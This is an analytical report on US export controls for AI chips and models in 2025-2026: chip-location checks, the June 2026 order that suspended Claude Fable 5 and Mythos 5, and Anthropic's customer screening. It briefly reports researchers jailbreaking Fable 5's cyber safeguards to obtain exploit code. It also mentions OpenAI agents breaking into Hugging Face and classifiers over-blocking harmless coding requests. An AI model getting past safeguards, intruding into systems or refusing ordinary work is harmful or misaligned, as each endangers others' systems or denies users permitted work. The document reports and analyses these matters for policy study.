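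The Affiliates Rule shows that a trade negotiation can take an export rule out of force. BIS suspended the rule under the truce that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in October 2025, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Defenders of the exchange can say that the United States got something valuable and could still list any dangerous subsidiary by name. Critics can say that the suspension brings back the slow, company-by-company work the rule was meant to end, and that exporters have little reason to pay for ownership checks that the next negotiation may make unnecessary. The critics have the better argument about enforcement, although the truce may have been worth it for other reasons.

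The government could also weaken the remote-access rule without suspending it. BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, so it could approve nearly all of them during a period of good relations with China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some direct sales to China, replacing a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy some chips while its request to rent others is still pending.

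The Affiliates Rule takes effect again on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again, and the period for existing data centres to obtain licences ends about five weeks later.

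## Rules attached to the chip: location checks and on-chip controls

BIS's rules on ownership and remote use both require somebody to investigate a company. The Chip Security Act, a bill the US Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would apply to the chip instead. Every advanced AI chip sent abroad would need a way to check that it had not gone to China or another restricted country, regardless of who bought it.

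A rule attached to the chip is probably the best candidate for one that binds without anyone first identifying the effective controller. Megaspeed changed its name, its owner and its chief executive within a few years, but a chip can keep the same serial number and cryptographic key for as long as it works.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. The bill arose partly from a House committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

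Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, though Congress had not published the final text at the time of the report.

The details below come from a version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June. It gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Any of these would count:

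- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- "ping-based" location checks, which use a trusted server to test where a chip is;
- another method, or a combination, that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a restricted country.

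Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and it could satisfy the Act with audits alone. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic" and wants some to be unannounced, as with nuclear inspections.

Congress has weakened the bill over time. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year. The March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of restricted countries. The June version only allows Commerce to require these reports. If Commerce did not, a company could learn that its chips had stopped responding and not have to report it.

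The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if foreign chips outside the rules had become a serious problem that other export powers could not solve.

Who would have to comply is less clear. The main requirement applies to "any covered integrated circuit product", and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" the requirement should bind. The text exempts companies that only manufacture chips for others, but not designers such as Nvidia. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the main duty to fall on exporters. Commerce could also demand information from anyone who designs,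 sells, distributes or guards the chips, and penalise violations under existing export law.

### How signal delay locates a chip

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In the basic design, it works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that the server has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
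3. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and works out how far away the chip could possibly be.

The signal has to travel there and back, so the maximum distance is its speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so it covers 1,500 km in 5 milliseconds, and the chip must be within that distance of the server whatever path the signal took. If the signal travelled through optical fibre all the way, at about 200,000 km a second, the limit falls to 1,000 km.

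The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 8, and the limit in fibre would be 800 km. But the server can subtract the signing time only if it knows the chip could not have signed faster.

Even a rough limit on a chip's distance from a server can show that the chip is outside China, the fact that matters most for export controls. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, the island off China's south coast, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. It could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. To tell which, the system's operator would need faster replies or several servers in different places, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

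A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip, so a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer may not have moved. A slow reply means only that the server could not confirm the chip is nearby, and someone then has to investigate the cause.

The check also does not show who is using the chip. If Alibaba rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the chips will pass every location check because they are where the exporter said they would be. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would study ways to detect illegal access as well as illegal diversion, but the mechanisms required within a year would only have to detect diversion. Remote use would still fall under BIS's separate rule on rented chips.

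### Metering, licences and proofs

Researchers have proposed controls that would reveal or restrict what a chip does as well as where it is. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Mechanisms that would give a regulator more information about training tend to be less ready.

On-chip metering is in the "requires research and development" category. One design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. Nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but these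 are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers this option the weakest against an uncooperative owner.

An expiring licence would go further by letting the chip do only a set amount of computation before it stopped and needed a new licence. This proposal could put the most pressure on a hidden controller, who would have to apply for a renewal or have someone else apply. A regulator could refuse the renewal without knowing who was behind the application. But the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, so Congress would probably have to pass another law to make expiring licences mandatory.

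Proof of training would let a developer show that its account of a training run is true, ideally without revealing its data or code. A regulator could use this proof to check whether a model had stayed under a legal threshold.

| Control | What a regulator could learn or do | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Establish how far a chip could be from a trusted server | Available in Nvidia's software, but with no public measure of how well it detects diversion |
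| Metering | Count the operations a chip has performed | In development, with no working prototype |
| Expiring licence | Refuse further use of a chip | In development, and dependent on the same kinds of design as metering |
| Proof of training | Check a developer's account of what it computed | Early research; Ansari lists it among the least mature mechanisms |

In *Beyond Training*, a later paper on controlling models in use, Ansari (2026) equates "requires research and development" with roughly five to ten years. This is similar to the estimate Ansari cited for metering, which was up to eight years in all. Ansari also argues that these mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is the standard in nuclear verification.

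### Nvidia's objections and its own software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

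Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software now supports Foster's account. On 30 November, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia had originally described the software as "opt-in" and promoted it as a way to monitor power use, heat and errors.

A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses this data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. Customers can use the results to show BIS inspectors where their chips are.

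The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each did two and a half times the work of an H100, 100,000 chips would provide little more than 1% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. It has not announced an installation deadline for the software, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also has not announced a penalty for customers who refuse the software. Nvidia could stop selling to them, but its earlier "no sell" list apparently did not stop Megaspeed's purchases.

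The largest chip company now requires its customers to use location checks, so it is hard to argue that they are infeasible. The argument that they are untested is stronger. Customers who install the software willingly have little reason to fake their location, so its performance with them is weak evidence of how it would perform with smugglers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also doubts that location checks would work at scale, and warns that mandatory mechanisms could make chips less secure. It compares these mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s with built-in access for investigators. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip, and only one commercial phone included it.

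Supporters can reply that Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and that Commerce would have to study new vulnerabilities before adding stronger mechanisms. The Clipper comparison is much more convincing against a remote off-switch than against a location check, which does not need access to the customer's data. Still, a program that sends information out of thousands of data centres is an attractive target, and its security would depend on how well Nvidia and its customers maintained it.

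Some customers might gain from the checks. The House Rules Committee's draft suggests that if the United States could detect smuggling more easily, it could relax other export controls and let more countries buy larger shipments.

### Where identity comes back

Regulators can follow a chip through any number of shell companies, which is the argument for attaching rules to it. But those rules still depend on people to run the checks and respond to the results.

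Someone has to confirm which keys belong to genuine chips. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's online service does this, so BIS would rely on the company that sold the chips. Nvidia is easy to find and within reach of American courts, but it may not want to report a customer that spends billions of dollars.

Someone also has to keep a register of the chips. Huizenga's text allows Commerce to record each exported chip's location and "current end-user" but does not require it to, which Rehman considers a mistake. Without the name of an owner or operator, BIS might know that 5,000 chips in Malaysia had stopped responding to location checks but not whom to ask about them. Even the name of a front company would help. With an entry for "Megaspeed", BIS would have known where to send inspectors, though not whether Alice Huang ran the company.

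Commerce would need staff to follow up on the alerts. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to create work for about ten more people at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. Those people would also write rules, process licences and prepare reports for Congress. If companies exported a million chips and one in a thousand failed a check each month, BIS would receive 1,000 alerts a month, or 100 for each new employee. Many would probably come from the same few sites, and companies would resolve some themselves, but ten people could not investigate many serious cases at once.

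Without a kill switch, BIS could respond to a missing chip only by pressuring a person or company. It could inspect the site, refuse the buyer's next licence or seek a prosecution. BIS doesn't need to know who secretly controls the chips to inspect a site or refuse a licence, but a prosecutor has to show who moved them or ordered someone else to. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. On this evidence, the controls can't replace that enforcement, but they can give the institutions much better information.

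Megaspeed shows both the benefit and the limit of location checks. Singapore's police could not prove where its servers had gone after they left for Malaysia. Records of signed replies might have shown which chips were still near Malaysia and when the others stopped replying. Police could have used that evidence without first settling whether Tan or Huang controlled the company. But if the chips never left Malaysia, the records would have cleared Megaspeed of smuggling without showing who was using the chips.

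Under one of the Act's options, an American company can vouch for its chips only if it certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control of them, including their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce would have to verify this from the start, which means finding out who actually runs the data centre.

### Chips already sold and chips outside US reach

The Act's main requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not normally cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there. Commerce could still try to verify the location and ownership of chips exported earlier. It might also argue, as it does in its remote-access rule, that a change in how a data centre uses its chips counts as a new transfer. If the courts accepted that argument, the Act could cover some older chips.

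Software can cover older chips without replacing them, but less fully than newer ones. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the two newer generations can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. For chips already smuggled into China, the software would depend on the cooperation of people who have strong reasons to refuse.

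The Act does not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make without American technology. These chips are a small share of the world's computing power now, but a costly or unpopular requirement on American chips could help Chinese chipmakers sell more. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies dominating chip production, and that this concentration may fade before the more ambitious mechanisms are ready.

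The June text also excludes chips in the United States. It would not require location checks on the chips at Colossus 1 in Memphis or Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, even if their owners used them to train the world's most capable models.

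## The June 2026 order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of the chip rules would let the US government withdraw a particular model from its users, but a Commerce Department letter had that effect in June 2026. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days.

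### From the launch to the lifting of controls

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

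Researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and supplies many of its computers, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The law firms Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and HSF Kramer say Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's statements mention no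 deadline, only that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic disabled both models that night.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, to organisations on a list called Annex A, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic.

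Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

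Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended.

### Which models and which people the order covered

Some accounts describe the order as covering only Fable 5. HSF Kramer does so in one passage but names both models in another. Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter that refers to "a single AI model" but names two models in its subject line.

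The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter, and its report, reposted by News Times (2026), quotes the main sentence. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Confusion about this is understandable, because the jailbreak concerned Fable 5 and far more people were using it. HSF Kramer also dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, but according to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, the April model was an earlier one, Mythos Preview.

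Anthropic described the order as barring "any foreign national", which is slightly broader than the letter. Under US export rules, a lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person. An Indian citizen with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5, but one on a work visa could not. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as nationality to apply the order exactly.

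### A licence requirement sent by letter

BIS usually sets export controls by publishing rules. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment. BIS had sent Nvidia such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

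The letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's regulations lets it require a licence for exports that pose a risk of military-intelligence use.

The second ground doesn't fit the order very well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Even if Commerce had a good answer for Chinese users, that answer would be hard to extend to a Canadian programmer.

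On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about this, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the Export Control Reform Act's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

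If Kessler is right, Commerce can cut off foreign access to a commercial product without consulting any other department. By comparison, adding Megaspeed to the Entity List required a committee vote.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

Suppose a French engineer on a work visa in Texas asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs in a data centre and sends back an answer. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the US counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order is based on the assumption that Anthropic exports something to France when it lets her use the model. Lawyers have considered three possibilities for what is exported.

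The controlled item could be the model's weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis published three days after the order, argues that weights fit export controls most cleanly because they are the technology itself. But the engineer never receives the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly, including some of the researchers the company might need to repair the safeguards.

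The model's answer could be the export. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 told the engineer how to build such software, that answer might well be an export. But most answers don't contain such information, and Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models, not on particular outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

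Or it could be access itself, which is the broadest and weakest theory. BIS's earlier guidance had left cloud services outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that House members also thought controlling remote use required a new law.

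Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible, which gives away some of what the weights contain, though more slowly than handing over the weights themselves. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reverse-engineer the machine-readable version of a program into something like its original source code, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export.

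That comparison works for the engineer in Texas but less well for a user in Paris, since sending machine-readable software abroad is an export. But Anthropic sends the Paris user only answers, and the model stays on the servers. Commerce had a strong case for employees who could handle the weights and a much weaker one for almost everyone else. Its November rule on rented chips avoids part of this difficulty by requiring the licence when somebody ships the chip.

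Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a category for model weights, but BIS had already abandoned that rule.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its programmers include Canadians who work from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm.

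Legion argues that the order exceeds Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The emergency powers act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion says the models qualify. It asked the court to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

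There is no public record of a ruling. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so the government could easily argue that the court had nothing left to decide. American courts sometimes hear such a case anyway if the government could issue and withdraw a similar order before a judge can rule. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, seems to have had this in mind when he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. But Legion would probably have to show that it was likely to suffer the same harm again, and the conditions Anthropic accepted may make a repeat less likely. The legal question could therefore remain unresolved until Commerce sends another letter.

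### How a narrow order became a global one

Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, but took from 2024 to November 2026 to restrict Megaspeed. The difference is mostly that Commerce knew whom to write to and Anthropic had good reason to obey. Anthropic is an American company, its executives live within reach of American prosecutors, and anyone with an account could have seen whether it had shut off the models.

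Commerce only had to identify the company that could switch the models off, and that company's name was on the product. The government did not have to settle who ultimately controls Anthropic, so it made no difference that evening whether the founders could outvote the Long-Term Benefit Trust or how much influence Amazon and Google had through their contracts.

Customers also used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable access there, which implies that the shutdown had included those clouds, although Lutnick had addressed his letter to Anthropic. A similar letter to OpenAI might not stop access through Microsoft, which has its own licence to OpenAI's models, so Commerce might have to send Microsoft a letter too.

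Identifying the users was much harder. Anthropic wrote that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A user's internet address gives a rough location, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. A payment card doesn't show citizenship, and an employer's account can serve people of many nationalities.

Even an accurate check of users' nationality would have left Anthropic at legal risk. Suppose 100 million people used Fable 5, half of them foreign, and Anthropic could correctly identify 99% of the foreigners. Half a million foreign users would still have got through, and each could have been a violation of an order that threatened criminal charges. Asking everyone to prove their status might have worked eventually, but Anthropic couldn't have done it in an evening.

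Anthropic therefore shut off access for everyone, including American citizens, although the order restricted only foreigners. This was a cautious reading of the order, though it's hard to see what else Anthropic could have done that night. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply more precisely.

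The 26 June permission let Anthropic check whether a customer was one of the organisations in Annex A instead of sorting individuals by nationality. That is practical for Mythos 5, which has a small number of institutional users. For Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, a list of approved organisations would have excluded most of the public.

The episode also shows how much the government can depend on the company it is giving orders to. Commerce had no credentials for Anthropic's systems and could not have disabled any accounts itself. If Anthropic had refused, the government could have prosecuted its executives or tried to make the cloud companies switch off their machines, but either would have taken longer.

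### Buying power, requests and voluntary review

In the first half of 2026 the administration also put pressure on AI developers in ways that relied on other kinds of power.

| Measure | Who had to act | Legal force | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June | Anthropic | Licence requirement with criminal penalties | Everyone lost access to two models |
| Supply-chain designation | Pentagon staff and contractors | Binding in Pentagon procurement | Contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work |
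| Request about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | None that the government has cited | A smaller first release |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Voluntary | The government can test a model before its release |

#### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the limits a developer can put on its customers. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for anything lawful, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

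The designation used the government's power as a buyer, and contractors had to carry out much of it. It did not switch off a model for the public or stop Anthropic from selling to other customers. Contractors have to find out whether they use Anthropic's models in Pentagon work, including inside other suppliers' products. This is another identification problem, although contractors can at least check their own records.

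Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one on 27 August. She found that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that openly enforcing a contract didn't qualify.

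On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude, whatever its motives, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

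The majority's reasoning implies that a developer still has much control over a model it has delivered. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, almost any developer would control its customers' models, since almost all developers train refusals into their models and update them.

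Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks one of the two designations, but the other remains in force, which is enough for the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out.

#### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations while agencies assessed its security. OpenAI agreed. The government published no order and cited no law requiring OpenAI to comply.

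It is hard to call this request purely voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight and had no assurance that it wouldn't get the same letter. But the request did much less damage to users than the order. OpenAI could decide whom to admit before anyone depended on the model, so it didn't have to cut off existing users or find out their nationality.

The government may have first made a request to Anthropic too. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked the company to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused. The House members asked Commerce whether and when it had made such a request. If Sacks is right, the government sent the letter after Anthropic refused a request, which makes OpenAI's cooperation easier to understand.

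#### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on pre-release review. It lets developers give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can examine its cyber capabilities. It also calls for criteria to identify the "covered frontier models" that need this review. The order describes the review as voluntary and expressly says that the order creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. HSF Kramer reports this more accurately than Fried, who writes that the order "requires" companies to provide access.

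Taking part in the government's pre-release review doesn't protect a developer from export controls. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but Commerce restricted the model three days after its release. The review can still be useful. Amazon found a jailbreak after earlier testers had reported none, but no review of a few weeks will find them all. Still, a company deciding whether to take part now knows that it could receive a letter even if it cooperates, though refusing might also provoke one.

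After the episode, Anthropic promised to do more than the executive order calls for. It offered the government expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power for government research.

Some lawmakers want the government to have clearer power to stop AI systems. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Commerce's order, which is consistent with sponsoring the bill, since he can want the government to have this power and still want Congress to decide when it may be used.

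### The security case and the critics' case

The government's defenders point to the capabilities Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If somebody could remove Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with an account might have had those abilities. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

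Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, calls the government's case persuasive for a more modest reason. It argues that officials who fear that foreigners are getting dangerous technology should stop the export first and settle the technical argument later. If the shutdown turns out to be unnecessary, customers lose some days of work, but nobody can take back knowledge that has reached an attacker.

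Anthropic replies that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. It also says that testers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

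The government has published no comparable evidence, so outsiders can't properly judge how serious the danger was. On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Officials may have had other reasons they could not disclose, but Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a better classifier and promised closer cooperation, which suggests he did not think the model was too dangerous for foreigners to use at all.

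The argument for acting first is also much stronger for a shutdown of a few days than for one of 18 days. Commerce could have put its evidence in writing for Anthropic on the first evening and set a date for review. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by then.

The critics object most to the lack of a process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter, but with outside assessment and protection against favouritism. Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth, who was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic, but clear published criteria would have made it much easier for Commerce to show that it hadn't.

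Customers abroad cared little whether Commerce or Anthropic was right. Fried quotes a French government advisory council on AI, which called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* describes a similar reaction in India, where the order strengthened calls for domestic models and computing power.

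American officials who want to limit China's influence should take these reactions seriously. Chinese developers already offer cheap models, many of which customers can download and run themselves. The more often the US government interrupts access to American models, the more attractive those alternatives become, even when they are less capable.

Foreign customers also had few ways to protect themselves. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and prepare for sudden loss of access, which usually means keeping a second supplier ready. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 could not have regained access by applying for a licence, because in his letter Lutnick told Anthropic, not its customers, to apply.

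## How AI companies and cloud providers check who their customers are

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality when the June 2026 order arrived, but it had been trying to screen business customers by ownership since September 2025. That month it banned companies with majority owners in China and other countries where it doesn't offer its models, wherever the companies were based. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that no US AI company had limited its sales this way before. The US government proposed requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are in January 2024, but it does not appear to have finished the rule.

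### Anthropic's ownership ban

Anthropic's terms already prohibited the use of its Claude models in certain countries, but the company explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that businesses from those countries kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. A location check can correctly place such a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, without revealing anything about its parent company. Anthropic was concerned about the parent because Chinese law can require companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that these customers would use distillation to copy its models.

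Anthropic's ban covers any company whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported country, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The wording could also cover other kinds of control, so Anthropic could turn away a company whose 40% Chinese shareholder appoints the board. The US Affiliates Rule would treat that stake only as a red flag. The Decoder reports that the ban also applies to customers who use Claude through cloud services.

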